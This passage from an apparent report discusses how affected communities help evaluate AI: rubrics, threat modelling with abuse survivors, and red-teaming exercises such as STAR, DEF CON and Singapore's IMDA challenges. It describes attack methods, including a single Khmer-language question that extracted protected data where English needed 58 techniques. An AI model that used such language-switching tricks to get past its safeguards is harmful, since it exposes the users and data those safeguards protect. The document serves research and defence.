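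The researchers then went back to a classroom of 13- and 14-year-olds, most of them multilingual, and asked four students about their own conversations. One of them, Ximena, had been dividing 91 by nine when she told her friend that maths made her angry. GPT-5.1 labelled the remark off-task. Ximena objected, "I was talking about math but not in a good way."

A better model might not have satisfied her. The experts defined off-task talk as talk that doesn't concern the task or how to engage with it, and an adult could reasonably label her complaint that way. F1 measures only how well the model's labels match the adults' labels, so a model with a perfect score would still repeat any mistake in the adults' category.

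Ximena isn't a neutral judge, since few students would like a record that says they weren't working. The study also involved only four students in one class. But her argument doesn't depend on her honesty, because the transcript shows she was in the middle of a calculation. Whether her remark should count as off-task depends on the purpose of the measure. The label does little harm if a researcher is counting the steps in a solution, but it would remove the remark that matters to a teacher who wants to know which students are struggling.

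The F1 scores warrant some caution because the researchers looked at the errors, revised the definitions, corrected inconsistent human labels and then retested the model on the same transcripts. The score for spotting questions rose from 0.717 to 0.947, mainly because the human labels had changed. Correcting bad labels is sensible, but new transcripts would give a fairer test of the measure.

### Disagreement within a group and between groups

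Asking the community doesn't always produce one answer. Participants in the workshops run by Johnson and colleagues disagreed about the appropriateness of 33% of the pictures overall, and of 63% of the pictures of pallanguzhi, a board game from Tamil Nadu. The researchers left contested features out of the rubrics.

One contested feature of the cane was red tape, which often signals that the user is both deaf and blind. Leaving it out of the rubric lets canes pass with or without the tape, which seems better than GPT-4o's own rubric, which required a red band on every cane. But a generator could then stop drawing red bands altogether without losing a point, and a deafblind person might mind that a great deal. Johnson and colleagues recognise that keeping only what people agree on may favour the dominant view within a group.

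Evaluators could instead give a separate score for each view, or ask participants to discuss a disputed criterion until they agree. Separate scores preserve the disagreement, but the developer must then choose between them. Discussion can produce one rule, as it did in the disability organisations, but it takes months and some members may accept a rule they dislike.

A rubric that works for one group may be wrong for another. Johnson and colleagues say that their rubrics are specific to the places where they made them, and that a cane rubric from Tanzania might have different criteria. But all three communities shared two more general concerns: whether an object could do its job and whether anyone could mistake it for something else. Evaluators in a new place could start with those two questions and let people there supply the details, which would be quicker than starting from nothing and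 safer than copying the British rubric.

### What a release threshold would require

None of these instruments yet produces scores reliable enough to decide whether a developer can release a model. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the racing boat pictures when the researchers accepted none, so a rule requiring at least 10% acceptable pictures would have approved generators that never drew the boat correctly. Before relying on a judge, a developer would need to test how often it catches each important fault, on pictures that weren't used to write or adjust the rubric.

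The test would also need more pictures. The best generator in the study, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, drew nine acceptable canes out of ten. A generator that gets only 70% right in the long run would still get at least nine right in about 15% of ten-picture tests. Evaluators need about 400 pictures of each object to estimate a success rate of around 90% to within three percentage points.

Someone would also have to set the pass mark. The credit study shows that members of the public can do this, but no lender had agreed to act on the limits they set. A company would have to say in advance what it will do if a model fails. The community-scorer researchers suggest that developers could also use scorers to train image generators, but a scorer used for training could no longer serve as an independent test. OpenAI's guides on emotional reliance have the same problem.

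A reliable rubric for drawings of canes could plausibly join the ordinary safety tests that a company runs on every new version, with a rule that the new model must do no worse than the old one. It wouldn't belong among OpenAI's tracked risks, because badly drawn canes don't cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. Credit ratings have more serious consequences, but those also fall well short of a catastrophe.

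All four studies concern representation, fairness or education, and none tests whether affected people can help measure catastrophic misuse. The community-scorer researchers removed violent and sexualised pictures before the leads saw them, and say they haven't validated the scorers for detecting extreme harms. Participants in the studies knew things the researchers didn't, such as what makes a cane usable for a blind person. But few of the people an engineered pathogen might kill would know which laboratory steps a model should refuse to explain.

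## What do affected people add to threat modelling and red teaming?

Computer security specialists had a similar gap in their knowledge well before anyone tested chatbots. They knew a lot about how a stranger could break into a phone, but their threat models rarely included a husband who had bought his wife's phone and knew how to unlock it.

### The attacker who knows the password

Conventional threat models in computer security assume an outsider who must get past a password or a firewall. In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues showed how poorly this assumption fits abuse by a partner. They held 11 focus groups in New York City with 39 women who had survived such abuse. They also interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers, who between them had helped hundreds of survivors.

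The participants described 27 types of attack, many of which required no technical skill. Twenty participants mentioned abusers who had bought the victim's devices, and 27 mentioned abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan. Other abusers guessed passwords or forced their partners to reveal them. Some tracked their partners with ordinary location-sharing or parental-control apps.

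Freed and colleagues used these accounts to define a new kind of attacker, the "UI-bound adversary", who is already logged in and does harm through the ordinary user interface (UI), using the same menus and buttons as everyone else. Testing whether outsiders can break in won't show what this attacker can do.

People also do harm outside the home without breaking a system's rules. Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, gives spammers, bullies and makers of deepfakes as examples. He cites Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, as saying that such attacks caused most of the harm there during his time.

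The problem is still hard to fix. Hutchings explains in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* that a parent checking that a child has reached school and an abuser spying on a partner are doing technically the same thing. A company can't block the abuser without breaking the feature for the parent. Hutchings recommends the HARMS threat model, which prompts designers to consider harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance.

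With a checklist like HARMS, a designer who has never met a survivor can consider the threat from an abusive partner. Experts can reuse what earlier survivors taught researchers, which is a reasonable argument against consulting survivors about every new product. But the checklist needs updating as people's circumstances change. *SoK* (2023), which gives advice on research with people at high risk, mentions activists whose threat models changed with their country's politics.

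### Workshops on people's own fears

In *Participatory Threat Modelling*, Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues (2021) asked people to name the dangers themselves, whereas Freed and colleagues already knew which danger they wanted to study. About 90 people took part in eight workshops, half of them in person in the United Kingdom and half online. The researchers advertised on noticeboards and social media, and worked with groups that included Victims of Image Crime and the Oxford branch of Extinction Rebellion.

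The organisers began each workshop by asking participants what they wanted to protect in their online lives, what made them feel threatened and what they wanted to improve. Participants could answer anonymously on their own devices, and their answers appeared on a shared screen for others to discuss. The organisers then helped participants improve their security, and the workshop ended with a general discussion.

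Participants mentioned stolen passwords and online banking, but many were more concerned about their reputations and relationships. "I'm more worried about being socially shamed, publicly shamed, than someone stealing my money," one said. A trans participant's country didn't let them change their name to match their gender, so every bank payment risked outing them. Survivors of image-based abuse described strangers who kept sharing links to intimate videos that pornography sites refused to remove.

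The bank example is the most useful for an evaluator. The bank's software could work correctly, with no attacker involved, and still expose the customer to harm. Someone who has never had to hide a legal name might not think to test for this.

Slupska and colleagues say that many of these threats are missing from existing threat models. But they didn't have a panel of experts do the same exercise, so the study can't show how many of the threats experts would have missed. The participants were mostly well educated and fairly comfortable with technology, and 65.6% of those who gave their gender were women. The researchers had introduced themselves by describing their own experiences and motives, which may have influenced what participants said.

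The analysis roughly shows how quickly a new group runs out of new concerns. After the first workshop, the list had 18 topics and 29 themes, and the rest of the material added five topics and eight themes. So a dozen or so people raised most of the broad subjects, although a topic as broad as "harassment" can cover many different threats.

Asking people what threatens them can make them feel threatened. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), which used the method with young women living alone in China, acknowledges this priming effect. The method can also be slow. One researcher interviewed for *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) had run workshops with teenagers for more than a year before starting the formal study.

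### Matching testers to the people under attack

A red team has to show that a model fails, which a workshop's list of worries does not do. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested whether members of a group are better than non-members at provoking a model to attack that group, or at recognising when it has done so.

In January 2024, 225 people in the United States tried to make an unnamed commercial model break its content rules. Software wrote the instructions for each attempt by combining up to five settings: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a target group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group made half of the hate speech and stereotype attacks.

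Two people then judged each conversation. If their ratings were far apart, a third person read their reasons and gave another verdict. The judges normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also had outsiders judge some conversations for comparison.

Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables don't support that figure.) Hate speech accounted for most of the difference, with 50% against 41%. The gap on stereotypes was three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The two sets of judges also rated partly different conversations, which may explain some of the difference.

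Members of the group did no better than outsiders as attackers. They succeeded in breaking the assigned rule 26% of the time, compared with 29% for outsiders, and this difference too could be due to chance. In this experiment, belonging to a group helped people recognise harm but not provoke it. The instructions may partly explain the result. They told everyone which rule to break and whom to target, so a tester who knew of a different danger had little opportunity to use that knowledge.

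A higher rate of flagging isn't necessarily more accurate, since there is no independent answer to check it against. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more inclined to excuse a reply that contained a disclaimer, but they were stricter when the model didn't challenge a user's prejudice. Weidinger and colleagues give priority to the people the speech would hurt. That is partly a moral judgement about whose opinion should count, and the higher rate alone can't justify it.

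The judges also had no say in the rules, which came from the company's content policy.

### Where red teams look and where users complain

Open-ended red teaming gives testers more room to find problems that nobody predicted. Burden argues that evaluators need it because the number of tests required for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Five features with ten options each already produce 100,000 combinations, and a general-purpose model can do tasks that vary in far more than five ways.

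Freedom to explore doesn't guarantee that testers explore widely. Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with those from two exercises that had looser instructions: Anthropic's 2022 red teaming and a 2023 public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. They also included conversations that ordinary users of a commercial model had flagged because it behaved in a way they didn't want. Software sorted samples of all four into 20 clusters, and reviewers named the clusters. Five of them show the contrast:

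| Subject | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |

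The exercises with looser instructions concentrated on different subjects from the scripted one, but did not cover a broader range. All three red teams almost entirely missed the subject that users flagged most often.

Users may flag an answer only because it was useless, so the first column doesn't measure danger. The testers in STAR also couldn't upload files, which would help explain the zero for image analysis and software. Because the exercises used different people and models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. Still, a red team looking for what it has overlooked could start by reading conversations that users flagged, which would take little effort.

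### Public contests with preset tasks

The DEF CON contest was much larger than a company's usual red team. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that 2,244 people, including 220 students from 18 American states, had 17,469 conversations with the models. Participants tested eight models in two and a half days, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

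One of the organisers, Austin Carson of the nonprofit SeedAI, explained the purpose in a report by the broadcaster KQED: people from different backgrounds speak and think differently, so they will use a model in ways its developers don't expect. But participants chose their tasks from a board, where eliciting a false claim about a historical political figure was worth 20 points and eliciting bias against a particular group was worth 50.

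The red-teaming contest described in Mislove's (2023) White House account, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, was better suited to finding new ways of producing known failures than to finding the new risks mentioned in the title. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, the main findings were that the models were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easily led into false statements.

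A later DEF CON contest came closer to an open search. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, it asked participants for flaws that the model card (the developer's summary of what a model should do) did not capture. Participants therefore got no credit for flaws the developer had already disclosed.

### Singapore's exercises

IMDA, Singapore's government agency for digital development, involved participants earlier in the process. For an exercise in November 2024, it recruited 54 specialists from nine Asian countries in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Before testing began, the specialists gave examples of bias from their own societies and voted on the three categories that mattered most in each country, as IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes.

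Indian participants asked to test for caste bias, which wasn't among the organisers' nine categories. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young. South Koreans added physical appearance, which was also missing from the organisers' list. The American benchmark on which IMDA had based the discussion already included physical appearance, so whether a hazard counts as new depends on which experts' list it is compared with.

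The vote also left disability and sexual orientation without categories of their own in the contest, because no country put either in its top three. Participants could still raise them under a category for problems unique to their country. But a group that is small in every country can easily lose this kind of vote, however badly a model treats its members.

The specialists then questioned four models as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks. They flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or 60%. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online. Annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 flags, or 61%.

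The similar rates don't establish that the online participants were as good at spotting bias as the specialists, because the two groups had different amounts of time and came from a different mix of countries. The rates also don't show which group found more serious or more unusual faults. The specialists were experts on culture rather than AI, and many were describing prejudices in their own societies, so the same person can be both an expert and an affected person.

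Some of the successes are less impressive on inspection. One tester told a model in Hindi that a neighbour cooked smelly food and asked it to say in one word which part of India the neighbour came from. The model named the state of Uttar Pradesh. The model would have done better to question the premise, but the tester had asked for a stereotype. IMDA acknowledges that some prompts were leading, and suggests reversing the order of the groups when a question offers two, in case the model just picks the first.

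IMDA ran another exercise in 2026, this time on security, with more than 80 people from 14 countries. The participants tried to extract protected data from simulated apps in seven preset tasks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to succeed against one app in English, while a single simple question was enough in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia.

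This example involves only one participant and one app, and if the participant tried English first, that attempt may have helped with the second. But it suggests that knowing a less common language can matter in an area that developers do test. Security specialists working only in English would have overrated the app's defences.

### Counting what a second group adds

Comparing lists of distinct hazards would show what one group adds to another better than counting accepted flags, because two people can flag the same fault. Suppose experts list 40 hazards of a new chatbot, affected people list 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The affected people have added 18 hazards, for a total of 58.

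The overlap can also provide an estimate of how many hazards neither group found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch has marks. In the example, the experts had already found 12 of the affected people's 30 hazards, or 40%. If experts find 40% of all hazards, then their own list of 40 is 40% of the total:

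N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

By this estimate, 42 hazards are on neither list. The lists share so few hazards that the margin of error for the total number is wide, from about 65 to 130, even if every assumption holds.

The most important assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that a hazard on the experts' list is no more or less likely than any other to appear on the affected people's list. Suppose instead that both groups named ten of the 12 shared hazards because of news coverage. Without these ten, the experts found 30 hazards, the affected people found 20, and only two were on both lists. The estimate for the other hazards is then 30 × 20 / 2 = 300, which makes the total 310 instead of 100.

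The formula instead overestimates the total if the groups look in different places. For example, there might be only 80 hazards, 40 technical and 40 domestic. Suppose experts find 32 technical hazards and 8 domestic ones, while affected people find 6 technical hazards and 24 domestic ones. The lists would probably share about 10 hazards, so the formula would give a total of about 120. Both kinds of dependence are likely in practice. In the table above, for instance, each red team concentrated on different subjects.

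Somebody also has to decide when two differently worded hazards are the same. If a stricter judge accepted eight matches instead of 12, the number of hazards the affected people added would rise from 18 to 22, and the estimated total would rise from 100 to 150.

Even the count of 18 can overstate what affected people add, because a second team of experts would also have found new hazards. A fair experiment would give a second expert team the same time and money. If that team added 11 new hazards, the affected people's advantage would be seven. STAR included a comparison of this kind for attacks, and it did not show the advantage one might have expected.

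A count also ignores severity. Seventeen of the 18 new hazards might be annoyances, while the other could kill someone. Evaluators could ask a panel to rate how severe each hazard is, without telling the panel who proposed it, and then test whether the model can cause it. But since judges in STAR disagreed partly according to who they were, the panel should include affected people, and evaluators should report those people's ratings separately rather than only as part of an average.

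### What victims know and what they don't

Survivors and workshop participants contributed facts about people's lives that are hard to work out from a description of the technology, such as who was in danger, from whom, and in what settings. Some survivors in New York said that an abuser would take their phone to stop them calling the police, so a safety feature that depends on the victim's phone may fail when she most needs it.

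People also know the workarounds they rely on. Some queer participants in the workshops used detailed privacy settings to control what each audience learned about them. A designer who simplified those settings to make the product easier to use could remove their protection without noticing. Affected people can also explain how serious a harm is to them, as did the participant who feared public shame more than theft.

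Affected people often know much less about how an attack works. One survivor suspected that her abuser could hear her voicemail through their phone account, but told Freed and colleagues she didn't know what he was doing. Hidden surveillance succeeds because the victim is unaware of it. Professionals who work on many cases can see patterns that no single victim could, which is one reason the researchers interviewed so many of them.

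The gap between what affected people know and what evaluators need to know is wider for weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A nurse may know how long a ward can manage without electronic records, but not whether a model can find an unknown flaw in the hospital's software. Nobody has lived through an AI-assisted pandemic, so evaluators can't learn from people's experience which biological abilities to test. Members of the public asked to suggest such abilities would probably draw on films.

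### Dividing the work

Affected people could set the scenario, and experts could then test whether a model makes it feasible. For the small clinic with a neglected server, staff would describe which systems patients depend on, which old machines they are afraid to switch off and how they share logins on busy days. Security specialists would build a safe replica with those weaknesses and measure how much a model helps an attacker. The staff would then explain how the resulting damage would affect patients.

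The staff can give the specialists details of the setting without being told how the attack works. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep the public out of the technical testing, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of choosing the scenario.

*Security Through Care* (Slupska, 2021) adapts four questions from Shostack that can structure threat modelling for a person stalked by a partner. The questions are which features of the product an abuser could use, how the abuse would happen, what design change would reduce it, and whether monitoring for abuse shows that the analysis was right. Survivors are best placed to help with the second question. The first and third also require people who know how the product works and can change it. Shostack notes that some critics of conventional threat modelling had no access to developers or lacked technical knowledge, which would make those two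 questions hard to answer.

In the stalking case, an evaluator could give a model invented photographs and messages and measure whether it helps locate the person in them faster than ordinary search tools do. The evaluator would also have to test the same request from someone with an innocent purpose, such as a parent looking for a missing child. If a safeguard blocks both requests, testing can't determine whether the protection justifies blocking the innocent one, so the developer has to decide.

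Survivors should also check the proposed remedy. Hutchings warns that an abuser who discovers that a partner is seeking help may become violent, so a well-meant alert on a shared account could put somebody in danger. The research could also endanger a survivor, for example if an evaluator sends a workshop invitation to a phone her partner can read. *SoK* recommends that researchers write a threat model for their own study early on, which might lead them, for example, to question family members separately.

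## Who should be consulted, and how much should their view count?

Survivors of partner abuse are an obvious group to consult about stalking because the harm falls on them. For most AI systems, several groups have a claim to influence the evaluation, and they may want different tests.

### Who has a claim

Suppose a hospital plans to buy an AI tool that decides how soon each patient sees a specialist. The doctors who use it will know how it behaves on a busy day, so they can point out faults that a laboratory test would miss. But they may like a tool that saves them an hour a day even if it makes mistakes about patients they never meet.

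The patients are "decision subjects", Lenhart's term for people to whom a decision applies (*The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, 2026). They suffer from the tool's mistakes and may not know that software is responsible. Workers also have a claim to be consulted, including the booking staff whose jobs would change and the people who labelled the training data. Their livelihoods are at stake, though this could lead them to oppose a tool that is good for patients.

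Some patients, such as those who speak little English, face more risk than others. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, wants developers to begin with the people most likely to be harmed, because their input leads to specific changes that also protect everyone else. Testing for an average person can fail a large group, as it did in car safety. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, cite evidence that women were 47% more likely than men to be seriously injured in a crash, after testers had judged cars safe using dummies that resembled the average man.

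Some fixes, such as clearer letters to patients, benefit everyone. But if the hospital has a fixed number of appointments, moving one patient up the queue moves another down, and the most affected people aren't neutral judges of that trade-off. This is a reason to consult a representative sample of the public, who pay for the hospital and could all become patients.

Future people have a great deal at stake in irreversible harms, but they can't be consulted. Someone else has to speak for them, and there is no way to check whether that person is right. Still, we can fairly safely assume that they would not want to inherit a collapsed society.

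Who has the strongest claim to be consulted depends partly on how widely a harm is spread. An engineered pandemic threatens nearly everybody, so a random sample of the public is also a sample of the people at risk. If a harm falls mainly on patients who need an interpreter, a random sample of patients might include hardly any of them.

### Three traditions of participation

Young traces participatory AI to three traditions, which would change the hospital's evaluation in different ways.

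**Community-based research** comes from education, social work and urban planning. Researchers form a lasting partnership with the people a project affects and give them much of the power to decide. Patients who need interpreters might ask evaluators to count how often the tool delays an urgent case because it translated a symptom badly. They might also conclude that the hospital should hire interpreters instead of buying the tool. Participants can challenge the purpose of a system, but this approach tends to produce small, custom projects that are hard to extend to a product with users around the world.

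**Participatory design** began in the Scandinavian labour movements of the 1970s as a way to give workers more power. It has since become more of a method for improving products. In a hospital, doctors and booking staff would try out prototypes, and evaluators might add a test of whether a doctor notices and corrects a bad ranking. Companies find this approach easier to adopt, but it usually focuses on users and gives participants less chance to question whether the hospital needs the tool at all.

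**Deliberative democracy** mainly concerns legitimate ways to make decisions on the public's behalf. Organisers choose a random sample that matches the population on traits such as age and income, and the participants hear evidence and discuss it. A panel of 100 residents could decide how many extra delays to urgent cases would be acceptable in return for a shorter average wait, which would give evaluators a pass mark.

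Young's example of large-scale deliberation is a series of forums run by Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, where thousands of participants worldwide discussed questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young admires the scale but finds that such projects often produce rather abstract input, and worries that they dilute the concerns of the people most affected. For example, if 2% of the hospital's residents need interpreters, a panel of 100 will include about two of them.

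A developer could combine the methods by having people at high risk help write the scenarios, users test whether the safeguards work in practice, and a random panel set the acceptable level of risk. This gives each group a task that suits it, but the groups could still disagree about which scenario to test first.

### From information to a veto

Any of these groups could have a little influence or a lot. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation that separates token consultation from real power. Applied to a decision about releasing a model, four levels are useful:

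- **Informing:** the developer publishes its test results, and people can't change the decision.
- **Consulting:** the developer asks for people's views and then decides alone. The EU's drafters consulted in this sense when they took hundreds of submissions but wrote the Code themselves.
- **Co-deciding:** affected people share the power to choose the tests or set the pass mark.
- **Holding a veto:** affected people can stop the project on their own. Bondi and colleagues want community partners to have this power, and want everyone to agree on it at the start.

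Giving a community a veto makes sense when a project depends on something that belongs to it, such as recordings of its language, or when nearly all the harm would fall on it. A veto is much harder to justify for a model used worldwide. If dozens of groups each had one, at least one group would probably block any given release, and everyone else would lose the benefits.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects from public documents. The most common forms were community-led projects (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22). Only six projects were public consultations and three were co-governance. People most often took part in defining the problem (85 projects) or in governance (72). They took part in evaluation in 57 projects and in model training in only 16.

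These figures can't show whether mere consultation is rare, or what share of all participation has any effect, because Mushkani left out projects with no documented way for participants to influence decisions. The map also concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work and relies mostly on English and German sources, and Mushkani says it isn't a census. The evidence for individual projects varies too. On a three-grade scale, 98 projects got the top grade and 25 got the lowest.

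The map shows that many projects have involved affected people in evaluation, but it doesn't establish how much difference those people made or whether a leading AI company would give them the same influence over a release.

### One test, two harms

Imagine that a developer can afford one more test. Harm X affects 90% of people at a severity of 2 out of 10. Harm Y affects the other 10% at a severity of 9. Averaged over the whole population, the harms are

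X: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

Y: 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

A developer should test for X if it wants to reduce average harm, and for Y if it gives priority to the worst-off. A vote would probably favour X by 90 to 10, since most people have no experience of Y. Bondi and colleagues similarly warn that a majority might vote for a heavily polluting factory by a river, over the objections of the people who live at the site.

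A severity of 9 isn't necessarily 4.5 times as bad as a severity of 2, so researchers could improve the scores by surveying people on how many cases of X they would accept to prevent one case of Y. If the answer is more than nine, Y ranks higher even on average harm. The developer should also consider how much harm each test would prevent. If testing would prevent a tenth of X but half of Y, it would reduce average harm by 0.18 for X and 0.45 for Y.

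But suppose the original numbers are right and the two tests would be equally effective. The developer could ask people which rule they prefer, and 70% might choose the average. Following their choice because they are the majority would mean counting everyone's preference equally, and a defender of the people who suffer from Y could object to that. Asking only the people who suffer from Y would favour Y from the start. A survey can measure how many people support each rule, but somebody has to decide how to combine the answers, which raises the same ethical question.

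Both rules can go too far. Absolute priority to the worst-off would mean testing for a harm that affects one person at severity 9 before a harm that affects everyone else at severity 8. A compromise is to give extra weight to severe harms, for example by squaring the severity. X then scores 0.9 × 2² = 3.6 and Y scores 0.1 × 9² = 8.1, so Y comes first. Raising severity to the power of 1.4 instead would still put X slightly ahead, and the data don't determine which power is right.

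Bondi and colleagues recommend deliberation, in the hope that people with different values will find decisions they can all accept. Participants might settle on a cheaper version of both tests without agreeing on a rule. But if only one test is possible, they may need a rule for choosing it in case they can't agree.

Majority votes may also fail to rank three or more harms consistently. Suppose three equally large groups rank harms X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two-thirds of people put X above Y, two-thirds put Y above Z, and two-thirds put Z above X, so whichever harm comes first, two-thirds of people would put another above it. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings always satisfies a few reasonable conditions. Bondi and colleagues point out that this needn't stop people from designing systems that work well in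 practice. A developer could at least publish its rule for combining rankings before it collects people's views, so that it can't choose whichever rule gives the answer it wants.

### What patients influence in drug regulation

Drug regulators have given affected people a role alongside scientists for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration began engaging patients in 1988, after people with AIDS demanded a say in how researchers designed drug trials. According to Lenhart, it now has more than 200 patient representatives. Lenhart proposes a similar programme for decision subjects.

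Lenhart proposes a role for decision subjects that matches each part of a patient representative's work. Decision subjects would advise on acceptable error rates, as patients advise on how much risk is worth taking for relief from symptoms. They would help choose metrics and benchmarks, as patients help choose the outcomes that a trial measures. They would also help define an "AI incident", as patients help define a harmful side effect.

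Lenhart wants the government to start with the systems it buys, such as hiring software, and with standards for particular uses of AI. Representatives would get training, including help with feeling intimidated by experts. Lenhart also proposes evaluating whether the representatives affect final decisions.

Scientists still have most of the say in judging whether a drug works. FDA advisory committees had a median of 15 members at the meetings covered by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. Typically, only one member represents patients. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* notes that some committees have no patient representative, or one who can't vote. The committees only give advice, but the FDA's later action matched their advice in 85% of the 88 meetings.

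The same account describes a case in which patients' testimony seems to have outweighed the data. An FDA committee voted 7 to 3 against eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, because there was too little evidence that it worked. Hundreds of patients and supporters had come to the meeting, and the FDA approved the drug despite the vote. Ellis Unger, an FDA official who challenged the approval, wrote that patient-focused development means "listening to patient perspectives about what matters to them", not approving drugs on testimony that the data don't support.

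### Evidence that patients make a difference

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises companies on how to plan their trials, has tried to measure the effects of patients' advice. *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA* (Murphy, Bere and colleagues, 2022) analysed 371 surveys that the agency's staff completed between 2017 and 2020. Patients' comments led to further reflection in 52% of cases and changed the final advice in 20%. In 15% of cases, patients raised something that the scientists hadn't considered.

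When the advice didn't change, the patient had agreed with the company's plan about 90% of the time. So the advice stayed the same without the patient's agreement in only about 8% of all cases. If the staff's reports are accurate, patients who wanted a change often got one. But the agency was assessing its own programme, and the study doesn't show how large the changes were or whether they improved the trials. It also doesn't compare the patients' contributions with what another scientist would have contributed.

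There is better evidence for a narrower benefit, higher enrolment in clinical trials. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) combined studies that compared trials, or ways of recruiting for them, with and without patient or public involvement. In randomised studies, involvement raised the odds of enrolment by 16%. If 30% of the people invited to a trial would normally join, about 33% would join with involvement.

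The effect seemed much larger when the people involved had experience of the disease, but this comparison was exploratory, and other parts of the programmes may have contributed to the overall gain. There were too few studies to tell whether involvement kept participants in trials. Easier recruitment also doesn't show that a trial measured what patients care about, the benefit that matters most for AI evaluations.

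Oman (2025) warns in *Assuring Inclusive AI* that systematic reviews often exclude small participatory studies in favour of representative samples and randomised trials. Some useful evidence may therefore never reach decision-makers. But small studies are better at revealing a problem than at showing how much participation improves decisions in general, so reviews that included them would still need comparisons like the one by Crocker and colleagues.

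### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Patients usually know they are taking a drug, but a job applicant may not know that software rejected them. Lenhart acknowledges this difference and expects it to affect how the programme would work. A drug also has a fairly clear group of patients, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses. Lenhart thinks decision subjects should advise on particular applications and are less suited to advising on general standards for testing AI. The proposal would therefore do little to widen the tests a developer runs before releasing a general-purpose model.

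The FDA can also refuse to let a company sell a drug. In the United States, most AI systems don't have to meet testing requirements to enter the market, so representatives have no equivalent decision to influence. A government buyer can reject a hiring tool, but private employers can still use it.

A further difference is that patients who accept a drug's risks also hope to get its benefits, whereas a job applicant may be harmed by an error while the employer saves money. Asking applicants what error rate they would tolerate is more like asking people who live near a factory how much smoke they would tolerate than like asking patients about side effects. Applicants may reasonably ask for compensation, a right of appeal or a different system.

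### Consultation that changes nothing

Companies and governments can use participation for show. Lenhart cites a 2023 review by Corbett and colleagues, which found that many AI projects struggled to give meaningful influence to the people subject to the systems' decisions. Some patients have similar doubts about drug regulation. One participant in *Co-creating with patients an impact framework across the medicine’s life cycle* said that "patients don’t really make much difference" because scientists deal with the numbers. The patients advising that study unanimously disagreed.

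A partial remedy is to announce beforehand which decisions are still open, then publish what participants asked for and what happened. Mushkani would require a record of who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how. These records should include agreement as well as changes, because a participant who agrees with a good plan hasn't been ignored. Records can't force a company to listen, though. That requires giving participants a share in the decision or support from a regulator.

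Participation can also exploit people. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. The FDA covers its patient representatives' travel costs and lost salary when they attend meetings and training. Bondi and colleagues want communities to be compensated, and to be credited as co-authors if they significantly influence a project.

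Paying participants doesn't make it less distressing to describe abuse or read threats from a chatbot. Researchers can reduce the burden by starting with accounts that people have already given, and by letting participants stop without losing their pay. Participants who depend on a company for income may hesitate to criticise it, so it would be better for an independent body to pay them.

### Organised groups that speak for others

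People who have the time to serve on a committee often belong to an organisation. In September the FDA (2026) began a national search for consumer representatives, who should have ties to consumer or community groups and be able to analyse technical data. These requirements suit the work, but they favour people who are already involved in such groups and fairly well educated.

Such organisations can also have interests of their own. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative had an active role in a group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group received money from the company whose drug was under review. These ties were often not disclosed at the meetings. The study didn't test whether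 they affected votes.

AI companies could fund user groups and online safety charities in the same way. Organisers should therefore publish representatives' affiliations and the groups' donors, and could reserve some places for randomly chosen people. They should not exclude organised groups altogether. Lenhart argues that representatives who are active in a community can pass on many other people's experiences, whereas a randomly chosen patient may know only their own.

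### Worldwide models and secret tests

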